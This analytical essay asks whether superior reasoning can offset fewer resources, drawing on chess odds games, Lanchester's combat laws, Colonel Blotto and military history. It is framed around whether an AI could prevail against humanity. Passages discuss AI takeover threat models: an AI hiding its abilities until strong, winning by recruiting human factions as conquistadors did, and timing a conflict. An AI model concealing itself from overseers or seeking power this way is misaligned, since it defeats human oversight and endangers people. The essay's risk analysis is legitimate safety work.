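Superior play helps a chess program less when it has few pieces. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had only ever played about 15 ordinary games of chess, beat the program within ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. After some trades, the program had so few possible moves that the commenter could check each one for danger.

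Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a harder test set that year by Kaufman, who runs the programs on home computers. The program started each game without its queen, and its opponent started without one knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. In the first 300 or so games, with three minutes per player, the program scored more than 86% against international masters and a grandmaster. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. After more than 400 further games, Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, had won the prize. He won by 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on the first day.

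These results may slightly overstate the program's strength. The post with the online data suggests that people who start winning move on to a harder handicap while people who are losing keep trying, and that many match the program's speed and play too fast. On the other hand, the program models only how people play in general. A version that used its opponent's past games could exploit that person's particular weaknesses.

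A programmer can train a chess engine on human mistakes because websites have stored many millions of human games. An AI system facing a government would have no comparable record of how that government errs in a crisis. It would have a good deal of information about human error in general, but might be wrong about which mistakes these officials would make. If it gambled on a mistake they didn't make, its already bad position would get worse.

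### How much thinking time is worth

The programs' results depend heavily on how long their opponents have to think. The table includes the matches of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, which Kaufman reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

| Opponent | Handicap | Opponent's time | Games | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem players (average rating 2166) | Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | 31 | 71% |
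| Grandmasters in the world top 50 (average 2714) | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 59 | 75% |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 14 | 68% |
| Nakamura | Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 16 | 88% |
| Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | 34 | 41% |

At rook odds, the program performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games against top grandmasters and 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. According to Leela Chess Zero, this gap implies that the extra time is worth about 600 Elo points to a strong human, compared with a usual estimate of about 500 for ordinary chess. But the two groups of opponents differ greatly in strength, and even in Jerusalem the program performed about 100 points better against titled players than against the whole field. Some of the 600 points may therefore be due to the difference in opponents rather than the extra time.

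Over a 60-move game, the slow time limit gives a player 24 times as long as the fast one. If that is worth 600 rating points, each doubling of thinking time is worth about 130. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman thought Nakamura would break even at knight odds with ten minutes plus five seconds per move, three times as long as he had when he lost 14–2. That score corresponds to a rating gap of 338 points. Another forum member doubted that time could make so much difference, and at 130 points per doubling, tripling the time would be worth only about 200.

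The queen-for-knight challenge suggests that extra time helps more when a player has very little time. Players needed over 70 moves on average to beat the program, so the added second per move gave them roughly 40% more time, and the program lost more than 100 points. At that rate, tripling the time would be worth over 330 points, almost exactly what Kaufman's estimate requires. But the players had also had more practice by then, so the extra second probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

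In these games the human had more time, but in a real conflict the AI would probably have more. Chess also limits the advantage of speed because players take turns, whereas a fast army or hacker can act twice while the opponent is still thinking.

### What the chessboard leaves out

A chess player who starts without a rook must fight immediately, in full view and without allies, and can gain pieces only by promoting a pawn. A weaker side in war or politics often has other options, such as hiding its resources, building more, finding allies or staying out of the fight. titotal thinks that secret information, new technology and betrayal favour the more intelligent side.

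Production could matter most. Suppose the country that reasons better has an economy half the size of its rival's, but grows by 10% a year while the rival grows by 5%. It catches up in about 15 years, but if it has to fight after five, its economy is only 63% as large. The better reasoner gains a great deal from choosing when the conflict starts, and the richer side gains from forcing it early.

titotal's example of a large handicap is a dangerous AI that people discover early, when it still depends on them for electricity and computers and the world's armed forces are all against it. A reader replied that an AI clever enough to win later would not reveal itself while it was weak, since detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence. That is a fair objection to assuming early discovery. It doesn't make early discovery impossible, because a system can be much better than people at planning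 and still give itself away through an accident or an informer.

The same reader pointed to strategy video games, where the computer often gets far more resources at the hardest settings and skilled people still beat it reliably. These games include production and some hidden information, so they are closer to war than chess is. The wins show that a large handicap isn't always decisive. But the computer players usually follow simple scripts that people can learn to exploit, so the wins are weak evidence about how skilled people would do against a competent opponent with the same advantage.

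Alliances, which have no equivalent in chess, can help either side. A clever government may talk its rivals out of uniting, but a country that looks likely to dominate gives the others a strong reason to unite against it.

### Why numbers count twice

Chess results don't translate into soldiers or aircraft, but military theorists have a simple model that does. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked it out around the start of the First World War. Suppose A soldiers face B soldiers, and everyone can see and shoot at the enemy. Each soldier on the first side puts a enemies out of action per minute, and each on the second side puts b out of action. The two forces then shrink at the rates

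dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other gives aA dA = bB dB, and integrating both sides gives

aA² − bB² = constant

Under Lanchester's square law, a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each soldier times the square of the number of soldiers. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to get through. Suppose one side has A soldiers of effectiveness a, and the other has B soldiers of effectiveness b. If aA² is larger than bB² at the start, it stays larger throughout, so the second side runs out of soldiers first.

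Suppose 100 soldiers face 300, and each of the 300 disables 0.01 enemies per minute. In the first minute, the smaller side loses three soldiers, or 3% of its force. To inflict the same percentage loss on the larger side, it has to disable nine, or 0.09 per soldier. A side outnumbered three to one therefore needs soldiers who are each nine times as effective to be evenly matched.

If the 100 are only four times as effective, they are all lost after putting 76 enemies out of action, and the larger side has 224 soldiers left. Planning that made every soldier twice as effective would be a remarkable achievement, but under this law it would make up for being outnumbered by only 1.4 to 1.

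A good general can beat a larger army by fighting it one part at a time. Suppose 100 soldiers face 140 who are equally good. If they all fight together, the larger side wins with 98 left. But if the 100 can fight the enemy as two separate groups of 70, they beat the first group with 71 left and the second with 14 left. This soon becomes harder as the enemy's numbers grow. Against 300, the smaller side would have to split the enemy into nine separate groups just to fight to a draw.

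In other conditions Lanchester's linear law applies, and a side's strength is its effectiveness times its numbers. If the two sides meet on a narrow bridge where only ten from each can fight at once, the rest of the larger force adds nothing until someone falls. The same law holds when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger force fires more shots but also takes more hits. A side outnumbered three to one then needs only three times the effectiveness to match its opponent. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, published by the US Army War College, attributes the change from the linear to the square law to machine guns and artillery. That holds for guns with targets in sight, but artillery fired at an unseen enemy is closer to the linear law.

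A smaller side should therefore fight in narrow places and stay out of sight. An ambush is better still, because the hidden side can aim at the enemy, while the enemy can only fire back at the general area where the attackers are hiding.

Neither law fits missile warfare well, since a single volley can destroy a ship. Wayne Hughes, an American naval tactician, proposed salvo equations for this case, in which the number of hits is the number of accurate missiles minus the number the defenders shoot down. Suppose three ships attack nine identical ones. Each ship fires ten missiles, an alert ship can shoot down two, and two hits sink a ship. If the nine are alert, they shoot down 18 of the 30 missiles and lose six ships, and the remaining three then sink all the attackers. If the attack surprises them and they shoot down nothing, all nine sink. Three ships can therefore defeat nine by finding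 them first, which may depend on reasoning but also on scouts, satellites and luck.

### Cheap aircraft against better ones

In January 2026 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the paper uses the square law to compare a few excellent aircraft with many cheap ones. In the example, 300 advanced autonomous jets, able to destroy nine enemies for every jet lost, face 950 simpler drones, and the drones win.

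By the square law, 300 jets, each nine times as effective as a drone, have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and 950 drones have a strength of 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 304 left. They lose about 646 aircraft to destroy 300, or only about two drones per jet. The equations leave out chance, which is why ScienceBlog says the swarm wins "every time". With strengths this close, luck could easily decide a real battle.

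RAND took the ratio of nine to one from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had about that advantage over the propeller-driven American P-51D. Three times as many P-51Ds would have been enough to cancel it. RAND suggests that nine to one is probably about the most any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. But the engineers on both sides were human and worked at roughly the same pace. People who expect superior reasoning to win through technology would say that a side whose AI does decades of research in a few years could exceed that ratio, and one example from 1945 can't rule that out.

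In the past, quality usually looked like the better purchase because relying on numbers cost more overall. RAND argues that AI changes this by removing the pilot. An autonomous aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or years of pilot training, and an air force can store it like a missile and test it occasionally. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a drone similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie.

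At that price an air force could buy 4.7 drones for each fighter. To be worth the money, the fighter would have to be about 22 times as effective as a drone under the square law, but only 4.7 times as effective under the linear law. A fighter nine times as effective would be worth buying only under the linear law. Which law applies depends on whether most of the drones could attack at the same time.

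According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, most of the cost of building a fighter comes from things other than accommodating a pilot. If so, a drone that matched a fighter's performance would not be much cheaper, and most of the saving from building drones must come from accepting a worse aircraft. This weakens the claim that AI makes aircraft cheap to build, but not the point about training, which is a separate expense.

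RAND also describes "fog of war machines", AI software that would help forces hide by coordinating decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. RAND argues that these could defeat even a superintelligence, partly because combining reports from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Gwern's reply to similar arguments applies here too, since a commander needs a good guess about where the enemy's tanks are, not a provably perfect one. RAND's other, much stronger reason is that no intelligence can analyse information it doesn't have, and a well-made decoy gives the same readings as the real thing.

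The report expects the lack of information to limit the value of a brilliant AI general as well. Headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't. RAND therefore thinks armies will keep the present compromise, in which senior commanders set the aims and local ones decide how to achieve them. Faster communication would reduce this gap in knowledge, but an enemy has good reason to jam it.

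### Dividing a force over several fields

Lanchester's laws describe a battle after the armies have met. A commander must first decide how many troops to send to each place, usually without knowing what the enemy has decided.

Game theorists study this choice with a game called Colonel Blotto, in which two sides simultaneously divide their forces among several fields. Whichever side sends more force to a field wins it, and each side tries to win as many fields as it can. The economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal forces in 2006, showing that a side with half its opponent's force wins a quarter of the fields on average if both play optimally.

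Suppose two sides compete over ten fields, one with 100 units and the other with 50. The stronger side sends each field a random number of units between 0 and 20, all equally likely, while making the numbers add up to 100. If the weaker side sends ten units to a field, it has a 10 in 20 chance of winning there, and if it sends four, a 4 in 20 chance. Each unit therefore adds one twentieth of a field on average, and units beyond 20 on the same field add nothing. So 50 units win at most 2.5 fields on average, however cleverly the weaker side divides them.

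The weaker side can also guarantee itself 2.5 fields. It picks five at random, abandons the rest, and sends between 0 and 20 units to each of the five. Wherever it fights, it is as strong on average as its opponent and wins about half the time.

The result holds only if the fields are equally valuable, each side can divide its force as finely as it likes, and there are enough fields, which for a side with half the force means at least four. With only two fields, that side wins nothing, because the stronger side can match its whole force on both. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) applies the game to an American proposal to replace a few expensive systems with many small ones that commanders can combine in different ways. The size of each system matters in this game because a side whose 50 units of force consist of two large ships can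 contest only two fields.

The weaker side can use superior reasoning to win more than a quarter of the fields only if the stronger side plays badly. If the stronger side always sends 16 units to each of the same five fields and 4 to each of the others, a weaker side that works this out can send 5 units to each of the lightly held fields and 17 to one of the others, winning six of the ten with 8 units to spare. But the weaker side has more to lose from being predictable. If it always sends ten units to each of the same five fields, the stronger side can send 11 to each of those and a few to each of the rest, and win all ten.

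A weaker side's chances also depend on how many fields it needs to win. If it needs six of the ten, its chance is at most 42% against the stronger side's random strategy, which limits it to an average of 2.5 fields. If it needs only one, it can send all 50 units to a field chosen at random. The stronger side can match that force on only two fields, so the attack succeeds at least 80% of the time. To be sure of holding all ten fields, the stronger side would need 500 units, ten times the weaker side's force.

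## What past wars show about skill, information and resources

Lanchester's laws and the Colonel Blotto game take each side's strength as given. In a real war nobody knows that strength beforehand, so researchers have studied the results of past battles and wars to find out what decided them.

### Material strength and how armies use it

Ludvík (2015), in *The Poverty of Statistics*, checked whether military spending and army size predicted the winners of nine conflicts between great powers over the previous 160 years. The side that spent more on its forces before the war won six of them, and the side with the larger peacetime army won four. Nine wars are too few to say with much confidence how well either measure predicts the winner. Guessing by coin flip would be right for at least six of the nine about 25% of the time, and a measure with 80% accuracy would be right for six or fewer about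 26% of the time.

In *Military Power* (2006), the political scientist Stephen Biddle reports much the same for his field's standard measures of military strength, calling them "no better than coin flips" at predicting results. Experts can also be badly wrong about a particular war. Before the Gulf War of 1991, academics, officials and officers estimated American losses using computer models, historical comparisons and professional judgement. The closest estimate was more than twice the real figure, and the next closest was off by a factor of six. Most were off by a factor of more than ten, and some official projections by more than 200.

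Troop numbers look more important in studies of single battles. The economists Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt, in *On the Production of Victory* (2002), analysed battles from 1600 to 1973 and found that superior numbers still mattered a great deal, although other work at the time emphasised technology. Both findings can be true, because the country with the larger army doesn't always have the larger force at a given battle.

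Biddle's own explanation is force employment, the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its equipment. He argues that since about 1900 firepower has been so deadly that large groups of soldiers can't survive in the open. By 1918 armies had worked out an answer, which he calls the modern system. Small units spread out, use cover and move independently while other units fire to keep the enemy from shooting back. Infantry, armour and artillery support each other, and commanders hold reserves behind a deep defence. An army that masters this system escapes much of the enemy's firepower. An army that doesn't becomes more vulnerable as weapons improve, and superior numbers help it little because its troops are killed too quickly.

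Biddle tested his theory on two battles where its predictions differed from those of theories based on numbers and weapons. In March 1918 Germany attacked the British in Operation Michael, under conditions that should have strongly favoured the defenders. In July 1944 the British attacked in Normandy in Operation Goodwood, under conditions that should have favoured the attackers. Biddle's theory predicts success for the first attack and failure for the second, and the results fit it much better than they fit the other theories.

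Biddle also refought a tank battle from the Gulf War in a computer simulation. Researchers had visited the battlefield just after the war and reconstructed what each tank, truck and infantry team did from minute to minute. He ran seven variations, changing the weapons or the tactics and keeping everything else the same, and the results again supported him. His statistical tests, by contrast, had to rely on indirect measures because none of the databases recorded how armies had used their forces. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) points out that Biddle admits past predictions based on tactics, morale and leadership have done poorly. He adds that nobody has found empirical support for Lanchester's theory.

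Force employment depends mostly on training and organisation, so it isn't a reasoning advantage as defined here. Working out the modern system took a lot of thought, but after 1918 any general staff could read about it. Many armies still couldn't adopt it, because it is complicated and carries political risks. A dictator who fears a coup, for instance, may not want junior officers who act on their own initiative.

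Researchers who study why some countries' armies fight better also emphasize factors other than cleverness. Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, traced the apparent advantage of democracies to better-educated people, good relations between civilians and soldiers, and Western culture. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Measuring Military Might* (2010), the political scientist Michael Beckley disputes this and credits economic development instead. A government can improve its schools or its economy by reasoning well, but it has to start decades before the war.

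### The German soldier

Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel, tried to measure the fighting quality of armies. He scored the forces in several dozen battles in Italy and north-west Europe by their men and weapons, adjusted the scores for terrain, defensive positions and air support, and calculated who should have won and by how much. He attributed any gap between the calculated and actual results to differences in combat effectiveness.

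The discussion under Lawrence's *Their Wehrmacht was Better than our Army* (2020) quotes Dupuy's best-known estimate, that German ground soldiers, man for man, inflicted casualties on the British and Americans at a rate about 50% higher than they suffered. Dupuy also estimated that 100 Germans were worth roughly 120 British or American soldiers. The two figures agree under Lanchester's square law, where soldiers who are 1.5 times as effective can match a force 1.22 times as large.

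A remainder of this kind includes every error in the model. Suppose a good defensive position really multiplies a force's strength by 1.5, but the model multiplies it by only 1.25. The defenders will then appear 20% better than they are. That is as large as the whole German advantage, and the Germans were usually defending. Dupuy answered that the Germans had the same advantage when they attacked, which this error can't explain. In 1986 the American officer and historian John Sloan Brown argued instead that Dupuy's sample contained too many of Germany's elite divisions, so it compared the best German troops with more ordinary American ones.

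Even if Dupuy was right, his figure combines the effects of training, experience, morale and the freedom German sergeants and lieutenants had to make their own decisions. That freedom involves reasoning, since someone who can see the situation may decide better and sooner than a distant general, but nobody has separated its effect from the others.

### Individual commanders

A general's record would be better evidence of his reasoning if we could separate out the effects of his army. The data scientist Ethan Arsht tried this with a baseball method that compares a player's contribution with that of an average replacement. According to We Are The Mighty's *best generals ranked by statistics*, he took data on 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals from Wikipedia and adjusted for each general's advantage or disadvantage in numbers. Napoleon came first by a wide margin.

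If each side had one commander, the generals in these data fought little more than one battle each on average. By the rule for matches given earlier, a general who wins 60% of even battles needs about 11 of them for a 75% chance of winning more than he loses, so we can learn very little about most generals from these data. Napoleon fought enough battles for his record to be some evidence of his skill. But the method adjusts only for troop numbers, so his score also reflects the quality of the French army. The score is also a career total, which favours generals who fought often.

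Arnold, Chatagnier and Hollibaugh (2020) studied more than 250 battles of the American Civil War, in which the two sides had similar weapons and many of their officers had trained together. They rated commanders using detailed biographies. Competent commanders significantly improved the Union's results, while loyalty to the cause had a similar effect on the Confederate side. Competence is closer to reasoning than anything in Dupuy's or Biddle's data, but it also includes experience and the ability to run an army.

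The best evidence that a leader caused a result comes from studies of junior officers. *Frontline Leadership*, a study of the Union army, follows 2.2 million soldiers and the captains of their 100-man companies week by week. The researchers estimated each captain's quality from weeks without fighting, then found that significantly fewer men deserted under better captains in major battles. This held when companies changed captains more or less at random, so the difference wasn't just due to good captains being given good men. Economists working on the same subject found that a captain had more than three times as much influence on desertion as any general.

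The better captains were also more likely to die, which suggests that their men stayed because the captains shared the danger. The study isolates the effect of individual leaders unusually well, but that effect apparently came from their courage.

### Weak sides that refuse a fair fight

A weak army can look for a kind of war in which the enemy's strength matters less. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied how often this works in wars from 1800 to 1998. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because large states have commitments elsewhere. He included a war if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

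Arreguín-Toft calls a strategy direct if it aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, as conventional attack and defence do. An indirect strategy aims at the enemy's will. Weak sides do this through guerrilla war, and strong sides through what he calls barbarism, such as killing civilians or bombing targets of no military value. When both sides chose the same approach, the strong side won 76% of the wars. When one was direct and the other indirect, the weak side won 63%. The mixed wars lasted longer, 4.9 years on average against 2.7. Arreguín-Toft thinks the delay defeats the strong side, because its people expected a quick victory and turn against the war when they don't get one.

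Choosing the opposite approach can take skilled reasoning. On his measure, the United States and its allies were about 53 times as strong as North Vietnam. North Vietnam's leaders studied their early battles with American units and concluded that they would lose almost any large one. They began sending troops in so close that the Americans couldn't use aircraft or artillery without hitting their own men, and shifted more of their effort to guerrilla war.

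But insight isn't enough, because guerrillas also need places to hide, people willing to help them, and a readiness to leave their homes in enemy hands. France had the first two in 1870 and considered fighting a guerrilla war against Prussia, but surrendered when it faced losing Paris. An army also can't easily switch to guerrilla war, since its equipment and training suit one kind of fighting. And many of the movements that won after 1945 copied Mao Zedong's methods, so they didn't have to work out the strategy themselves.

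Weak sides have won more and more often, and Arreguín-Toft attributes this to the spread of guerrilla methods.

| Period | Wars won by the weak side | Wars in which the two sides took opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950 to the late 1990s | 51.2% | 22.2% |

The two columns rise together, but the growing share of opposite-approach wars can explain only a little of the rise in weak sides' success. Weak sides' success rate is about 40 percentage points higher in opposite-approach wars, and the share of such wars rose by about 16 points. That would add 6 or 7 points to weak sides' overall success rate, which rose by 39. Adrien Schu found a similar problem when he reviewed Arreguín-Toft's later book in the French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013). Even when both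 sides used the same approach, weak sides won 7% of wars in the early nineteenth century and 32% after 1950. Something else must have helped them, perhaps nationalism or the spread of modern small arms.

Schu also notes that the two sides used opposite approaches in only 22 of the 173 wars. Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side, which makes the weak look more successful than they were. He also accepts that the communists in Vietnam were losing the military contest by 1969, after the Americans had changed their methods. Schu therefore argues that how long each side was willing to keep fighting decided the Vietnam War, rather than how their strategies matched up.

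### France 1940

Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, although the Allies had more tanks and guns. It attacked the Netherlands and Belgium to draw the best Allied forces north. Meanwhile, most of its armour crossed the wooded hills of the Ardennes and drove to the Channel behind those forces. French commanders had thought a large tank force couldn't cross the Ardennes quickly.

The historian Ernest May argued in *Strange Victory* (2000) that Germany defeated France in 1940 largely through insight. German intelligence officers had studied how French and British commanders made decisions and expected them to react slowly. In war games the winter before the attack, an intelligence officer played the Allies as slow to react, and the German plan worked. Since the Germans had no overall advantage in equipment, the campaign is one of the clearest examples of a reasoning advantage between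 great powers.

The German plan was also a gamble. Weisiger points out that if the Allied generals had understood it sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. For several days, German vehicles were stuck in long traffic jams on narrow roads, where bombers could have done severe damage. French airmen reported the columns, but their commanders didn't act in time. Biddle notes that most German planners had expected a long war of attrition.

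An accident also helped produce the plan. An earlier, more conventional version sent the main attack through Belgium, where the Allies expected it. In January 1940 a German officer carrying parts of that version made a forced landing in Belgium, which gave Hitler another reason to change it.

A good decision can still be a gamble. If Germany had a 20% chance of winning a long war and a 40% chance with the Ardennes plan, the plan was the right choice even though it would probably fail. The victory is only weak evidence of the plan's real chance of success. Someone who began by thinking that chance was equally likely to be 40% or 80% should conclude, after seeing the plan succeed, that 80% is only twice as likely to be the correct figure.

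### Knowing the enemy's plan: Crete and Midway

In 1941 and 1942 Allied codebreakers twice learned the enemy's plan before a major battle. The Allies lost the first battle and won the second.

Before the Germans attacked Crete from the air on 20 May 1941, General Bernard Freyberg knew from decoded messages roughly when they would come and which airfields they would try to seize. He had about 40,000 British, Commonwealth and Greek troops against about 22,000 invaders. The defenders killed so many paratroopers on the first day that the attack nearly collapsed. But that night the New Zealand battalion defending the airfield at Maleme withdrew from the hill above it, because its commander had lost contact with some of his companies and thought the enemy had destroyed them. The Germans then flew in reinforcements and took the island in less than two weeks.

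Freyberg had kept many of his men on the coast to meet a landing by sea. Some historians think he misread one of the decoded messages. Others say he wasn't allowed to move troops to Maleme, in case the Germans guessed that the British were reading their signals. Either way, he knew the plan and didn't make full use of it. His men also had few working radios, little heavy equipment and almost no aircraft, shortages that intelligence couldn't fix.

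Before the Battle of Midway in June 1942, American codebreakers could read only parts of Japan's naval messages. They knew that an attack was coming at a place the Japanese called AF, and suspected that this was Midway, a small American island base in the Pacific. To check, they had the base report in an uncoded radio message that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards they read a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. The test was well chosen because it took almost no effort and the Japanese message could hardly have meant anything else.

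Admiral Chester Nimitz placed his three available aircraft carriers north-east of Midway to wait for Japan's four. On 4 June American dive-bombers wrecked three of them within minutes and the fourth that afternoon, while the Americans lost one carrier. The Americans were also very lucky. The torpedo planes that attacked first hit nothing, and most were lost. One group of dive-bombers found no ships where it expected them, and found the carriers only by following a lone destroyer. It happened to arrive at almost the same time as another group from a different direction.

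Knowing the enemy's plan helped more at Midway than on Crete because one successful strike can end a naval air battle. The side that finds the enemy first can sink the ships that would have hit back, as in the earlier example of three ships surprising nine. On Crete the defenders knew the enemy's first move, but the battle lasted for days and depended on what both sides did next. Nimitz also had enough ships to use what he knew, and with one carrier instead of three he could have lost even if he had known the whole Japanese plan.

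Both cases are information advantages under the definition used here, but the information came from brilliant reasoning by codebreakers, who needed intercepted messages and some machines but no larger army. Codebreaking is perhaps the easiest to trace of the ways superior reasoning has helped to win battles.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 he and his allies had captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa in the middle of the emperor's army. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, uses these conquests to argue that one group could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. He thinks a much smaller advantage could be enough.

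Kokotajlo adds a third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and captured several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean in the years after 1507. He argues that three such conquests by people from the same corner of Europe within a few decades are unlikely to be luck. Better weapons helped, but armoured men could still be killed and gunpowder was scarce. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, so he infers that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy. He thinks they got this from experience, since the Spanish and Portuguese had been seizing foreign territory for generations and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

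The most common objection is that disease helped the Spaniards win. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, after the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out with heavy losses, and killed the new emperor before the Spaniards returned. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed an earlier emperor before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons then fought a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that disease gave Albuquerque no such help, and that even if it reduced the empires' strength by 90%, the Spaniards still beat a far larger opponent. Critics answer that a society that loses most of its people can lose nearly all its ability to organise. Most of the population loss came in the decades after the conquest, which supports Kokotajlo. But a simple percentage doesn't account for the early epidemics killing rulers at critical times.

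A stronger objection is that Cortés depended on allies. About 98% of his army were local people, most famously from Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. The historian Ross Hassig argues that they were pursuing their own aims and used the Spaniards as much as the Spaniards used them. So the war was mostly between large Mexican armies, and comparing 500 men with an empire is very misleading about the odds. Kokotajlo accepts that allies played this part but thinks it supports his argument, because a small group that can recruit others doesn't need to be strong itself. He imagines an AI doing the same by advising one human faction against another.

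His critics also think he underrates the weapons. The Aztecs and Incas had no steel, guns or horses, and small groups of cavalry repeatedly scattered thousands of foot soldiers who had never fought against horsemen. Later Inca armies, more used to horses, did better in open battle. The Portuguese had a comparable advantage at sea because their ships carried heavy cannon.

It is hard to judge how clever the Spaniards were, because so much of the evidence comes from them. They wrote to justify what they had done, and Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, describes how their accounts present the conquest as a just war and its victims as childlike. In his letters to the king, Cortés gave himself the credit. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), argues that his supposed strokes of genius, such as finding local allies and seizing the ruler, were standard practice among Spaniards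 in the Caribbean. This fits Kokotajlo's point about experience, but experience is a form of information. Cortés knew how such invasions usually went and Moctezuma, the Aztec emperor, didn't, so we can't tell which of them reasoned better.

Kokotajlo's claim that there were few failures alongside the successes is true of the two great empires, but not of Spanish expeditions in general. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. Even Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. Kokotajlo has since read several histories of the conquests and says his overall opinion hasn't changed. His narrower claim, that a conqueror needn't begin with more power than everyone else, holds up well, but it is much less certain how much superior cunning contributed.

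### Germany after 1941

By the end of 1941 Germany was at war with the Soviet Union, the British Empire and the United States. Even if Dupuy was right about German soldiers, an enemy force 22% larger than theirs would have cancelled their advantage under the square law. According to figures in Richard Overy's *Why the Allies Won* (1995), Germany's three main enemies built about 163,000 aircraft in 1944 and Germany about 40,000. Some of the Allied aircraft went to fight Japan, but the gap was still far too large for that much extra skill to close.

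An advantage in skill also faded faster than an advantage in industry. Germany's experienced soldiers and pilots died, and fuel shortages left new pilots with much less flying time than their opponents. Meanwhile, the Soviet army learned from its defeats. However well a German division fought, it couldn't reach the factories in the Urals or Detroit that replaced the tanks it destroyed.

The historian Cathal Nolan argues in *Do Generals Matter?* (2019) that brilliant generals win battles and campaigns, but the side that can absorb defeats, build a coalition and keep fighting usually wins major wars. Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae, Napoleon won at Austerlitz, and Hitler's armies won almost continuously from 1939 to 1941, yet all three lost their wars. Nolan concludes that war is too complex for even a genius to control.

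Nolan gives many examples but doesn't count how often quick victories have lasted. Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks in 1866 and destroyed France's main armies within a few months in 1870. Nolan recommends avoiding decisive battles and letting the aggressor exhaust itself, but a government also has to choose that strategy, often against its generals' wishes. A better reasoner could be more likely to choose it.

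Production also depends on reasoning. By Overy's figures, the Soviet Union made about 24,000 tanks in 1942 with 8 million tonnes of steel, while Germany made about 9,000 with 29 million. Germany used more of its steel for other things, and the Soviet Union received some supplies from its allies. But the Soviet Union also concentrated on mass-producing a few simple designs, while Germany kept changing its models.

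Germany's leaders were poor strategists. In August 1941 the army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, wrote in his diary that Germany had expected to face about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. In December Hitler declared war on the United States, whose economy was far larger than Germany's. The war shows that a moderate advantage in battle can't make up for a large disadvantage in production, but a side with better judgement at every level might never have attacked the Soviet Union, so we can't tell from this war what such a side could have done.

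### Which generals and wars enter the record

People choose their examples of strategic genius after they know who won. If all 6,619 generals in Arsht's data had fought ten battles each, with a coin toss deciding every one, six or seven of them would have won all ten, and historians would probably have credited them with skill. A short run of famous victories is therefore weak evidence of skill. Napoleon's record is stronger evidence because he won far more than ten battles.

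Nolan also thinks historians are biased toward bold attackers over cautious defenders because great battles make better stories, and that national pride leads them to call a general a genius even when his country lost. A general who prevented a battle by holding a strong position seldom gets a biography, although that may have been the harder decision.

Wars are also a biased sample of disputes. Biddle points out that states often compare their strength in peacetime and settle disputes accordingly, so they may fight only when something hides the true balance. Suppose that in 80 of 100 disputes one side is much stronger and would win a war 95% of the time, while the sides are evenly matched in the other 20. If the weaker side backs down in 70 of the 80 unequal disputes and everyone else fights, the stronger side will win about 65% of the 30 wars, compared with 86% if every dispute led to war.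 The finding that material strength predicts winners little better than a coin toss is therefore partly what we should expect, even if strength matters enormously. Biddle used a simulation partly because it can include battles that states normally avoid.

The same bias hides some of the value of reasoning, because a list of wars leaves out those that good judgment prevented. When both governments choose to fight because they expect to win, at least one of them has usually misjudged the war. Biddle remarks that if Europe's leaders in 1914 had foreseen four years of trench warfare, they might not have fought. A government that can see it would lose may offer terms instead, and one that can convince its rival that the rival would lose may get what it wants without a battle.

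## What AI has changed in wargames and wars so far

Researchers can put AI systems in charge of two imaginary states and run many crises, whereas nobody can rerun the summer of 1914 with better-informed leaders. Armies have also begun to rely on AI in real wars. In both cases we need to separate speed from better reasoning, because software that sorts a thousand satellite images in a minute may draw no better conclusions from them than a human staff would.

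### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

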